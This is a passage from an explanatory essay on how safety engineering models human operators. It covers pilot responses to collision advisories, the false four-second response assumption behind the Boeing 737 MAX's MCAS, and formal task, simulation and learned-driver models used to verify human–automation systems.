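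Compliance still seems to matter in close encounters. Michalski and Drozdowski found that pilots who followed a descend advisory passed the other aircraft with an average vertical separation of 407 feet, compared with 295 feet after weak responses and 60 feet after opposite ones. These averages come from only 4, 12 and 2 encounters, respectively.

Pilots' responses to changed advisories also matter, because a safeable advisory may depend on the pilot following the next one. Fortune (2015) reported that in an earlier Eurocontrol study of more than 800 flights, about 25% of pilots failed to take the correct evasive action, rising to 36% for follow-up alarms. In the later study, pilots did not follow, or did the opposite of, over half of the advisories that strengthened or reversed the first one. There were only about 30 such advisories, but they were issued when the first manoeuvre had not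 worked.

### Treating the delay as a number

Unlike the air-taxi pilot's yes-or-no answer, which is due at the next step, the response in the ACAS X proof has a time limit in seconds, so engineers can calculate how much delay a situation allows. In the example with 15 seconds' warning, the climbing aircraft clears the puck if

**25(15 − δ) − 39 > 100**

which means that δ must be less than about 9.4 seconds. Researchers could then measure in a simulator how many pilots start to climb within that time. The assumed number may still be wrong, as Boeing's assumption about pilots' response time was for the 737 MAX, but engineers can replace it with a better one without redoing the proof.

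Varying the numbers also suggests that studying what pilots do while they are reacting may be more useful than timing them more precisely. Raising the delays from 0 and 1 seconds to 5 and 7 adds about 0.6 billion situations in which no advisory passes if the pilot barely accelerates while reacting, and 3.2 billion if the pilot may accelerate at up to g/2. Jeannin and colleagues also let the second pilot overshoot the advised acceleration by more, which may explain part of the difference.

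The same theorem can cover some weak responses, because the climb speed is also a symbol. A pilot who climbs at only 400 feet per minute after a 5-second delay would count as responding in the US study, but gains 131 feet within 25 seconds of the advisory and 64 feet within 15. Engineers could put that speed into the proof and find where the advisory is still safe.

No value of δ represents a pilot who never responds. Training may reduce the number of such pilots. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, reported full compliance in 68% of their experimental runs and found a training programme effective. Airlines could track progress with the *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool*, which grades responses against the same 5-second allowance as the European study. For the pilots who still don't respond, engineers need either a machine that acts by itself or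 an estimate of how often this happens.

An average response rate is not good enough for that estimate. Londner and Moss simulated nearly 4 million dangerous encounters under different assumptions about how pilots respond. The calculated collision risk was higher when each pilot's chance of responding depended on the encounter than when it was an average for all climb and descend advisories. The average overstated the chance of a response in the encounters where responding would have helped most.

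## The Boeing 737 MAX: a safety argument whose pilot assumption was false

Boeing assessed the safety of the 737 MAX with a conventional safety assessment rather than a formal proof. In such an assessment, engineers list possible failures, judge how serious each would be, and show that the serious ones are rare enough. The assessment's conclusion, like the ACAS X theorem, depended on an assumption about how quickly pilots would respond. In October 2018 and March 2019, two crews faced a failure that Boeing had assessed, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

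### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and these engines tend to push the nose up when the aircraft is already flying at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing countered this partly with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) describes the original design of MCAS. It worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted. When the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse this movement with the trim switches on the control wheel. If the measured angle stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again 5 seconds later.

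The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, includes a December 2015 email in which a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single faulty sensor. When another engineer asked about faulty sensor data six months later, a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, but it did not do so on the accident flights.

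### How Boeing classified the hazard

A functional hazard assessment classifies each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the class determines how much protection the design needs. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which meant that it should be rare and might reduce control or add to the crew's workload. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, this rating was too low to require a second sensor.

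For more extreme manoeuvres, Boeing classed the failure as "hazardous", which required a probability of no more than 1 in 10 million. It multiplied the probability of the failure by a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be manoeuvring in that way, so the failure itself could be as likely as 1 in 10,000. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel that reviewed the certification for the FAA, objected to this calculation in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The panel thought the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests.

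Boeing told the NTSB that it made four assumptions about pilots, which it used for flight controls on all its models:

- they easily recognise an unwanted control movement and can counter it by moving the controls in the normal way;
- they need no exceptional skill or strength to do so;
- they act immediately to relieve heavy control forces, for example by using the trim switches;
- they follow the emergency procedures they have memorised.

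The relevant procedure was for a runaway stabiliser, one that keeps moving without a command. Among other steps, pilots flip two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim, then move the stabiliser by hand.

### Where the four seconds came from

Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within 4 seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review traced this number to FAA guidance for test flights. A test pilot who triggers a fault on purpose must wait before correcting it, to imitate a pilot caught by surprise. The guidance often allows 1 second for recognising the fault and 3 seconds for reacting. Manufacturers had used these test delays to predict how quickly airline pilots would respond.

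The 3-second figure dates back at least to guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. The panel found no studies that supported the numbers, and it cited a NASA study in which working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. Oddly, the guidance required a manufacturer to justify its recognition time only if it was shorter than 1 second.

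Boeing tested its assumptions in a simulator. Its engineers made the stabiliser move as MCAS would, and pilots reacted to the turning trim wheel, the heavier controls and the falling nose. But the engineers did not simulate a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, so these pilots never faced the other warnings that such a fault sets off. The test may also have moved the stabiliser too slowly. *How a dumbed down calculation helped Boeing certify 737 Max jet*, from BNN Bloomberg, reports that Boeing and the FAA considered pilots' reactions only to a stabiliser moving at 0.20 degrees per second, although MCAS could move it at 0.27.

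An early simulator test contradicted the assumption. In 2012, two Boeing pilots tested an unwanted MCAS activation during a tight turn. One recognised it and reacted in about 4 seconds, with help from a colleague. The other took more than 10 seconds and rated the result "catastrophic". An engineer then asked the pilots whether crews who knew about MCAS would react quickly enough, or whether Boeing should assume that some would not and use the highest hazard class.

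Boeing kept the lower hazard class. Six internal documents from 2015 to 2018 repeated the 10-second result, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that anyone had passed it to the FAA. The chief project engineer told the committee's staff he had learned of it only while preparing for his 2020 interview. The test turn was more extreme than the manoeuvres on the accident flights, so the result doesn't directly refute the "major" rating for normal flight, but it did show that a professional test pilot could take more than twice the assumed time to respond.

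Boeing also removed the description of MCAS from the draft crew manual, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review. The engineer in 2012 had asked about pilots who knew the system, but most of the pilots who later flew the aircraft could not learn about it from the manual.

### What the crews faced

The same failure occurred on three flights. The first crew landed safely, but the aircraft crashed on its next flight. The table draws on the NTSB's account, which relies on the preliminary accident reports.

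| | Lion Air, previous flight | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian Airlines 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left sensor reads too high by | about 20° | about 20° | about 59° |
| First MCAS movement | 10 s | 10 s | 9 s |
| Crew's response | Trimmed against several movements, then used the cutout switches | Trimmed against more than 20 movements | Trimmed against two movements, then apparently used the cutout switches |
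| Outcome | Landed | Crashed, 189 dead | Crashed, 157 dead |

On all three flights, the captain's control column began to shake during take-off, warning that the aircraft was about to stall. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's, which set off two more alerts. The Ethiopian crew also received a general caution. MCAS moved the stabiliser only after the crew had retracted the flaps, so the pilots were already dealing with several apparent problems when another began. None of these warnings indicated that a faulty sensor was their common cause.

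A runaway stabiliser normally brings none of those other warnings. It also keeps moving, whereas MCAS stopped when the pilots used their trim switches and started again later. The Lion Air 610 crew could therefore correct each movement and still not recognise the failure they had trained for. On the previous flight, the captain switched the electric trim off, then on again. The problem returned almost at once, so he switched the trim off again and left it off.

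After MCAS began to move the stabiliser, the Ethiopian captain took about 12 seconds to use the trim switches, three times as long as Boeing had assumed. After the second movement the crew apparently disconnected the electric trim, but the aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the controls. The flight data suggest that the electric trim was connected again about half a minute before impact. MCAS then moved the stabiliser once more, and the aircraft dived.

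Nine days after the Lion Air crash, and before the second crash, the FAA ordered an addition to the 737 MAX flight manual. It described the symptoms of a faulty sensor and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them in the cutout position. The second crash shows that a written instruction was not enough to make the assumption about pilots true.

### The argument, step by step

We can reconstruct Boeing's reasoning about normal flight from these accounts:

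| Step | On the accident flights |
|---|---|
| 1. An unwanted activation moves the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second. | Consistent with the design |
| 2. Pilots recognise it and respond correctly within 4 seconds. | **False** |
| 3. The stabiliser therefore moves only about 1.1 degrees before they respond. | False, because step 2 is false |
| 4. From there, pilots can return to level flight with the control column or the trim switches. | Not tested, because the stabiliser moved further |
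| 5. If the movement continues, pilots follow the runaway stabiliser procedure. | **False** as an immediate response |
| 6. Repeated activations are no worse than one. | **False** |
| *Conclusion:* an unwanted activation is at worst a "major" hazard. | False |

Step 3 calculates 0.27 × 4 = 1.08. The stabiliser's first movement on the Ethiopian flight lasted 9 seconds and would have covered about 2.4 degrees.

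The false steps are all operator assumptions. Step 6 looks like a claim about the machine, but it also depends on the pilots. If they fully undo each movement, the next one starts from the same place and the situation never gets worse. Suppose instead, with invented numbers, that each activation moves the stabiliser 2.4 degrees, the pilots trim back only 1.6, and they can hold the nose up with the control column as long as the stabiliser is no more than 4 degrees out:

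| Activation | Furthest out | After the pilots trim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4° | 0.8° |
| 2 | 3.2° | 1.6° |
| 3 | 4.0° | 2.4° |
| 4 | 4.8° (too far) | – |

These pilots respond to every activation and still lose control at the fourth. In June 2016, a Boeing engineer warned in an email that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up badly out of trim over time, but wrote in the same email that this was not a safety problem. Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that after two activations with no correction, the control column became too heavy to move.

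Because Boeing expected pilots to cope, it rated the hazard as major, and because of that rating it accepted a single sensor. A fault in that sensor could both activate MCAS and set off warnings that slowed the pilots' response to it. Boeing's engineers discussed some of these warnings at a June 2016 meeting about false sensor readings. They noted that other systems, such as the stick shaker, would also react and that MCAS was small in comparison, and they decided that no redesign was necessary.

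### What a formal method would have caught

A proof about the MCAS program alone would have missed the problem, because the program moved the stabiliser as its designers intended when its sensor gave a high reading. The House committee argues, however, that MCAS broke some of its own design requirements, so a complete set of formal requirements might have exposed other faults. A realisability check would also have accepted the pilot's contract, since one of the two pilots in 2012 did react in about 4 seconds. A team proof that assumed this contract would have succeeded even though the assumption was false.

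Adding faults to the model, as the air-taxi project did with its silent pilot, would have been more useful. A false reading from one sensor would have activated MCAS and, if the model included the cockpit displays, triggered the other warnings at the same step. Adding a slow pilot to the same model would have produced a counterexample in which the aircraft is lost after one hardware fault. The engineers would have learned that, after a false sensor reading, only a quick response from the pilot could prevent a crash.

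A better approach would be to leave the delay as a symbol, as in the ACAS X proof, and calculate the longest delay that the aircraft tolerates. This would be more informative than assuming that the pilots never respond, because few aircraft in manual flight would survive that. If the pilots can recover from a stabiliser that is *x* degrees out, they have *x* ÷ 0.27 seconds to respond. Engineers can compare that limit with measured response times, including the one above 10 seconds. Leaving the amount of trim as a symbol too would have shown that step 6 requires pilots to undo each movement completely.

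A probability calculation could have hidden the problem again if it treated sensor failures and slow crew responses as independent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the sensor fails on 1 flight in 100,000 and that 1 crew in 100 responds too slowly. If the two events are independent, they coincide on 1 flight in 10 million. If the warnings from the bad sensor make half of all crews too slow, they coincide on 1 flight in 200,000, which is 50 times as often. To find this link, an analyst would have to ask why a competent pilot might respond late. STPA, the hazard analysis described earlier, requires this kind of question.

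Still, a counterexample helps only if someone acts on it. The 2012 test was in effect an experiment with a slow pilot, and its result stayed in Boeing's documents for years. An engineer who believes that pilots respond within 4 seconds can dismiss a counterexample with a 10-second delay as unrealistic. To prevent this, a certification process would have to require evidence that pilots meet their contract, just as it requires evidence that the machine meets its own.

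### What the rules require

Section 25.1309, one of the two main places where US certification rules treat the crew's response, covers equipment failures. It requires designers to make dangerous failures rare and to warn the crew so that they can take corrective action. As the NTSB quoted the rule in 2019, designers also had to minimise crew errors through the design of warnings and controls, and their analysis had to consider the warning cues and the action required. The FAA's guidance let manufacturers assume that the crew would respond appropriately, partly on the basis that they had designed the system to minimise crew errors. A manufacturer that never examines the combined warnings has therefore not justified that assumption.

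As Neogi and colleagues summarise it, Section 25.1302 requires equipment that the crew uses to behave predictably and unambiguously, let the crew intervene and, as far as practicable, let them manage foreseeable errors. This rule might have prompted tests of MCAS with realistic warnings. However, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing did not identify MCAS as having to comply with the rule, and nobody designed human-factors tests for MCAS. In April 2018, six months before the first crash, CATA, an international group of certification authorities, recorded in *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flight crew* (2018) that regulators interpreted the rule differently.

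Two industry standards describe how to do the work. ARP4754B covers development, including how engineers check that requirements and assumptions are correct. Under ARP4761A, the safety assessment standard described earlier, analysts predict the crew's response to each failure. Both are recommended practices. SAE International's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* notes that other processes may be equally effective, and that the assessment of a design reused in a derivative aircraft may rely partly on service experience. Relying on experience is sensible when a part does the same job as before. The 737 MAX was a derivative, but MCAS used the stabiliser in a new way, so decades of experience with runaway stabilisers were a poor guide to how crews would react.

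Boeing had agreed to follow the previous edition, ARP4754A. The review panel found that engineers had not consistently updated the safety assessments as MCAS changed, and had not adequately reviewed or validated the assumptions behind MCAS's design. The standard already called for much of this work, so a better standard would not have been enough without someone to check that Boeing was following it.

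### What has changed since the accidents

The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes how Boeing redesigned MCAS and an independent board of specialists evaluated the new version. CBS News reported that Boeing has also acknowledged that its assumptions about pilots' response time were wrong. Changing how the industry justifies such assumptions was harder than repairing one aircraft.

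In 2019, the NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and to develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots. The Joint Authorities Technical Review wanted manufacturers to justify the recognition and reaction times for each failure instead of using a standard 4 seconds.

Europe's regulator, EASA, has gone furthest. In a statement quoted by the International Federation of Airworthiness, it acknowledged that crews' observed behaviour can differ from what manufacturers assume, and it proposed a structured method for checking those assumptions. FlightGlobal reported that the proposal was meant to fill gaps in the existing guidance, including on how pilots recognise and diagnose a failure. EASA's *Certification Memoranda Overview* (2024) lists the resulting memorandum, on assumptions about crews in safety assessments, as published in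 May 2023. Another memorandum, from August 2024, helps manufacturers decide whether in-service incidents involving human performance point to an unsafe design. This gives them a way to discover after certification, ideally before an accident, that an assumption is false.

Manufacturers have also produced guidance through the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA). GAMA's review of the accident recommendations (2023) covers crew assumptions and response times. Its *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) gives a method for predicting crew errors. Its *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025) deals with who should take part in tests. The choice of pilots matters because a test pilot who knows which fault is coming will usually respond faster than an airline pilot who expects a routine flight.

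The standards body SAE has moved more slowly. After the accidents, regulators asked its committees on development assurance and human factors to bring crew behaviour into the safety process. A joint subgroup, S-18H, began drafting reports on how specialists in the two fields should work together, starting with hazard assessments. A European group does equivalent work, and EUROCAE's *WG-63 SG-2* still listed the group's report on human considerations in hazard assessments as a draft after its target date of 30 June 2026. SAE's safety committee has also prepared AIR6913, a document on using STPA alongside the two standards. *A New STPA Standard for Aircraft Safety Assessment* (2025) lists human factors as one area where STPA can help.

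Work on the alerts is also unfinished. The NTSB asked for design standards for systems that direct pilots to the most urgent action when several alerts sound at once. Five years later, an advisory subcommittee welcomed a planned research project on such standards, but the project still lacked confirmed funding and could take several years (FAA, 2024).

In May 2025, Neogi and colleagues found that the industry had no agreed document on validating crew responses. That still seems to be the case in late 2026, since the report meant to begin filling the gap was a draft when last listed. However, companies certifying large aeroplanes in Europe have had EASA's method since 2023, and GAMA's guidance is available to anyone.

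The gap is wider for aircraft like the air taxi. EASA's memorandum addresses the rules for large aeroplanes, and certification rules generally assume that pilots use the aircraft as a tool. Neogi and colleagues expect that new ways of dividing work between people and machines will require more assumptions that past experience cannot support.

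## Models of the operator: task descriptions, simulation and learned behaviour

Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within 4 seconds. The assumption did not include the steps a pilot takes between feeling the control column shake and reaching the right switch, so nobody could check which step might go wrong. A model of what the operator does at each step would make that check possible. Researchers have built such models by writing down the operator's task, by simulating a whole team at work, and by learning a small model from a simulated person.

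### Writing down the task

A task model describes the steps an operator takes to do a job. In *Enhanced Operator Function Model (EOFM)*, Bolton and Bass present a language that gives task models an exact meaning, so that a model checker can search them together with a model of the machine. They demonstrate it on an air traffic control case.

An EOFM task is a tree that starts with an activity, such as "answer a sensor alert", and branches into smaller activities and finally into single actions, such as pressing a button. For each activity, the analyst specifies when the operator should start, repeat and stop it, and whether its parts have a fixed order. A translator then turns each activity and action into a small state machine that is ready, executing or done, and changes state according to those conditions. The model checker explores these state machines together with those that model the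 machine itself.

The team proof for the air taxi assumed only that the pilot answers every alert. In a hypothetical task model, the pilot reads the sensor name in the alert, compares the position on the display with landmarks outside, and then presses Agree or Disagree. One property to check is that the aircraft never changes sensors unless the pilot has first checked that particular alert. This property always holds if the pilot follows the task exactly.

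People don't always follow the task exactly, so the software also generates mistakes. One technique alters the actions by skipping, repeating or misplacing them. Bolton and Bass, in *Generating Erroneous Human Behavior from Strategic Knowledge in Task Models*, describe another, in which the operator misapplies the knowledge of when to do something, for example by starting an activity before its condition holds. Altering the actions in the air-taxi task produces these cases:

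| Generated error | What the pilot does | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped step | Presses Agree without looking outside | The aircraft switches to a wrong position if lidar and the IMU share the same fault |
| Repeated step | Presses Agree twice | A second alert appears between the presses, and the pilot accepts it unread |
| Misplaced step | Presses Agree, then looks outside | The pilot discovers the problem after the switch |

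All three violate the property. The double press is the most useful to find, because a designer could easily miss it but can guard against it, for example by making the display ignore any press in the first second after a new alert. The engineers would then run the check again, because the change might make the display ignore a quick, correct answer.

The number of cases grows quickly with the number of actions. If a task has ten actions and the operator can perform, skip or repeat each one, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 versions of the task. With at most two errors there are only 201, so analysts limit the number of errors in a run. The translation also affects the number of states. Bolton, Zheng and colleagues (2016) describe their earlier translation as straightforward but extremely wasteful in the number of states it produced, and present a replacement in *Improving the scalability of formal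 human–automation interaction verification analyses*.

This method needs no error probabilities, which is useful because the field has few good ones. It can also find mistakes that no operator has made yet. But it generates errors from the structure of the task, not from records of what operators did, and the task model describes what operators should do. A proof that uses this model therefore covers only operators who follow the procedure with no more than the permitted number of slips of the listed kinds. It would not cover the invented 737 MAX pilots who trimmed after every activation but never quite enough, unless the analyst had made the amount of trim part of the action. Observing operators can show whether they work within these limits.

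### Monitoring that nobody assigned

Some of an operator's tasks are missing from every task description. Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* (2026) reports a talk in which Pritchett, an aerospace engineer at Penn State, explained that under US rules a pilot in command can delegate authority to automation but remains responsible for the flight. The pilot therefore takes on the extra monitoring described earlier, even if the designers never counted it as a task.

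Pritchett and colleagues developed Work Models that Compute, a simulation platform that makes this work visible. Each action in the simulation has one agent that carries it out and one that is responsible for the outcome. If these are different agents, the software adds a monitoring action for the responsible agent and logs the information that must reach that agent.

In *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation*, Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2015) simulated three aircraft approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport under one air traffic controller. They divided the work into eight blocks, such as speed control, and combined five ways of allocating authority with five ways of allocating responsibility. Authority and responsibility matched completely in only 5 of the 25 combinations. In another combination, the only mismatch was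 that the crews had authority over their speed while the controller was responsible for it, yet the simulated controller still had three bursts of heavy monitoring in a single scenario.

Across all the combinations, an agent's total load depended more on what it was responsible for than on what it did. Giving a pilot's task to a machine while leaving the pilot responsible for it may therefore reduce the pilot's load much less than expected.

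The drone study that Neogi and colleagues summarise used the same platform to model a cookie delivery service. Five electric drones flew 30 missions, or 60 flights, in a simulated day. One had a degraded battery and, if nobody noticed, would eventually take off without enough energy to finish its flight. The Penn State researchers measured how often basic, full and extended monitoring detected the bad battery and how often each raised a false alarm, and found that none was perfect.

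One reason is that the agents did not all have the same information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that healthy drones land with 30–50% of their charge, depending on wind and load, while the degraded one lands with 20–40%. An operator who suspects every drone below 30% raises no false alarms but misses many of the degraded drone's flights. Raising the limit to 40% catches them all but also flags healthy drones that flew into the wind. An operator who knew the wind and the load could better tell the degraded drone from the healthy ones, but someone would have to send that information for every flight, and the operator would have to read it.

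Another reason is that the charge reading helps only if the operator looks at it before the next take-off, and in the study busy agents monitored too late. Neogi and colleagues add that a delayed delivery has immediate consequences, whereas a skipped check usually goes unnoticed because nothing was wrong. Airline crews counter this with crew resource management, which explicitly requires them to monitor one another. Neogi and colleagues suggest that new kinds of operation may need something similar.

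The monitor's score also depends on what counts as a correct warning. If the degraded drone has enough charge for the short flight ahead of it, a warning is correct about the battery but unnecessary for the delivery.

Pritchett said in the talk that human operators are poor monitors, citing a 1951 National Research Council report. Neogi and colleagues read the same report more narrowly, as finding that people are poor *passive* monitors. On the broader reading, the remedy is to take monitoring away from people, while on the narrower one a designer could instead give them something to do that keeps them involved. The simulations support neither reading, because their results come from how the work was divided and timed, with no real person watching a screen.

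Ijtsma and colleagues deliberately designed their simulated agents to act at once and never make a mistake. Bad results are therefore more informative than good ones. If a perfect controller has too much to monitor, training a real one harder will not help, and the designers should change the division of work. But a tired human might still fail at work that a perfect controller can handle. The drone study limited its agents' capability and workload, but the researchers assumed those limits. Neither study compared its simulated agents with real operators, and neither proved anything about all possible days. Even the bad results are slightly uncertain, because a real operator might notice something that the model leaves out, such as the same drone coming home low three times in a row.

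### Learning a driver by asking questions

In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) learned a much smaller model from a detailed simulation of a driver, then computed a controller that is provably safe against the small model. The simulated driver is a program in ACT-R, the cognitive architecture described earlier. Others have translated ACT-R programs directly into a model checker's language, but Hajnorouzi and colleagues explain that current methods for computing controllers can't handle such translations of full ACT-R models.

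The simulated driver follows another car along a single lane. It watches the time headway, which is the gap between the cars divided by its own speed, and changes its acceleration by

**k₁ × (change in headway) + k₂ × (headway − desired headway) × (time step)**

Suppose k₁ = 4 and k₂ = 1 (invented values), the driver wants a headway of 2 seconds, and the headway falls from 2 seconds to 1.5 in half a second. The change is 4 × (−0.5) + 1 × (−0.5) × 0.5 = −2.25, so the driver brakes, mostly because the gap is closing.

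To learn the small model, the researchers used L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. It works as follows:

1. *Query.* Feed the driver a sequence of headway readings and record each response.
2. *Group.* Treat two sequences as leading to the same state if the driver responds identically to everything tried afterwards.
3. *Test.* Build a state machine from these groups and compare it with the driver on many random sequences. If they ever differ, add that sequence to the records and start again.

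Hajnorouzi and colleagues divided headway into four levels. A few entries from their records show how the grouping works. The numbers are the driver's chosen accelerations:

| First reading | Response if the second reading is level 1 | Response if the second reading is level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0 | +2 |
| Level 2 | −3 | 0 |

A second headway reading of level 1 has no effect on a driver who started at level 1, but makes a driver who started at level 2 brake hard. The two histories therefore need separate states. The finished model had 13 states and 52 transitions, one from each state for each level of headway.

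Other entries are odd. After the readings 1, 2, 1 the driver accelerates at 2, but after 1, 1, 2, 1 the driver brakes at 2, although the headway has just dropped from level 2 to level 1 in both cases. Hajnorouzi and colleagues don't explain the difference. A driver who speeds up as the gap closes is a good test for a safety controller, but somebody should find out whether people do this or the simulation is flawed.

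### Computing a controller that wins

The next step treats driving as a game between the controller and everything it can't control. The controller wins if it can avoid a collision whatever the other side does within the model. A computer solves the game backwards by removing the collision states, then repeatedly removing every state from which the other side can force a move into a removed state, until there are no more to remove. The controller can always avoid a collision if it starts in one of the remaining states.

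In an invented example, the gap between two cars is 3, 2, 1 or 0 car lengths, and 0 is a collision. At each step, the driver may let the gap shrink by one car length. One controller can only give hints, which the driver may ignore, while the other can also brake to keep the gap from shrinking.

| Round | Removed if the controller can only hint | Removed if it can also brake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
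| 2 | 1 | nothing |
| 3 | 2 | – |
| 4 | 3 | – |
| Safe states | none | 1, 2 and 3 |

When the controller has no winning strategy, the designers can give it more power, as the second controller has here, or learn a more detailed model of the driver, which may show that the driver responds reliably to hints. The method thus helps them determine how much the controller must be able to do and how detailed the driver model must be.

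For the car-following task, the model checker Uppaal found a winning strategy with three modes that the researchers had defined beforehand. In the first, the car accepts the driver's acceleration. If headway or time to collision falls below a warning threshold, the controller gives the driver a hint to look again. Below a lower threshold, it overrides the driver and brakes.

A further stage is meant to correct the small model. The engineers run the new controller against the full ACT-R driver. If the controller fails, the small model must have missed some behaviour, so they feed the failed run back to the learner, obtain a better model and compute a new controller. Nobody has proved that this process ends. Hajnorouzi and colleagues did not use this stage in the driving example, so they have not shown how many corrections it would take.

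The safety guarantee covers only one simulated driver. The learned model of that driver is deterministic, so it has exactly one response to each history of readings, and the car in front follows a preset pattern. The main thing that varies is the error in the measured headway. Hajnorouzi and colleagues propose learning models that allow several responses, which would make the game harder for the controller to win and the guarantee more valuable.

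The property is also weak. It requires the follower's position to stay behind the leader's until the follower reaches its destination. If each position is a single point, a one-metre gap satisfies the property, although real cars would already have collided. A car that never moved would satisfy it too. Some lines in the published sample of results also look wrong. In one, the controller is in the mode that accepts the driver's choice and the driver brakes at 2, but the car accelerates at 1, and the paper doesn't explain why.

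Several steps separate this proof from a real driver. Hajnorouzi and colleagues modified a validated ACT-R driver model, then reduced it to 13 states using random tests, which can miss differences between the two models, and added the timing by hand. The proof covers only the step from the 13-state model to the controller. They also acknowledge that existing methods of this kind assume the controller can observe the driver's whole mental state, whereas in a real car that state has to be inferred from signs such as where the driver is looking. They leave tests with real drivers to future work, so it is still a hypothesis that the result applies to people.

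### Is human behaviour too open-ended to model?

A possible objection to all of this work is that people do things no modeller thought of. A driver may faint, brake for a plastic bag, or mistake a hint for an instruction to overtake. Hajnorouzi and colleagues concede much of this, noting that human thinking varies, depends on context and is only partly observable. They accept that no finite-state machine can exactly reproduce even the simulated driver.

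But leaving out an explicit model doesn't avoid the problem, because an assumption such as "the pilot responds correctly within 4 seconds" is also a model of a person, and a very crude one. A more explicit model makes more predictions, which gives researchers more chances to find where it is wrong. For example, the 13-state driver model brakes at 3 if its first reading is level 2 and its second is level 1, and researchers can use a driving simulator to check whether people do the same. Hajnorouzi and colleagues also want the controller to keep comparing its predictions with what the driver does on the road, to detect when its model no longer fits.

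This reply seems right to me in principle, but it depends on the mistake showing up in time. Researchers can correct a model only after seeing behaviour that contradicts it, and the rarest behaviour, which is often the most dangerous, is the least likely to appear in a simulator.

Engineers can partly protect themselves by including more behaviour in the operator model than they expect to see. The ACAS X theorem covers a pilot who accelerates the wrong way during the delay, and the generated errors in EOFM cover deviations from a written procedure. The machine must then be safe against a wider range of behaviour, and if the model allows too much, no design will be safe.

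### Rescues that nobody planned

Allowing for more mistakes still leaves out the operator's role in recovering from failures. Neogi and colleagues point out that aviation has largely relied on people to recover when automation fails or meets something its designers didn't foresee. They cite a 2013 review of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55% of these incidents, and no checklist or procedure covered the malfunction in over 45% of those cases, or about a quarter of all the incidents.

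According to Aerospace America, Pritchett said that technical malfunctions occur on roughly 20% of normal commercial flights and that pilots usually deal with them quietly as part of the job. Accident statistics leave out these flights because no accident occurred.

A model that includes only the operator's errors can therefore make removing the operator look safer than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over some period pilots' mistakes cause 3 crashes and pilots prevent 12 others that malfunctions would have caused. A machine that replaced them would make none of their mistakes but could handle only half of those malfunctions. Crashes would rise from 3 to 6, but a model of errors alone would show them falling to 0.

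Adding rescues to the models is difficult. A task model describes a procedure, and in many of these incidents there was no procedure. L\* can learn only how the simulated driver responds to the inputs the researchers chose. Neogi and colleagues write that researchers have mostly studied how people fail, so there is little data on how people succeed, and that the systematic study of such successes is only beginning.

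A pilot needs awareness, time and skill to step in and rescue a flight. Engineers can still protect the first two through requirements on the machine, without predicting the rescue. For instance, the air taxi's display could keep showing all three sensor positions after the copilot has rejected one, so that a pilot who doubts the copilot can compare them. Such requirements can conflict with the lessons of an error model. Analysts who use one often recommend blocking an action that would be a mistake in every situation they considered, but the pilot may need that action in a situation they did not consider.
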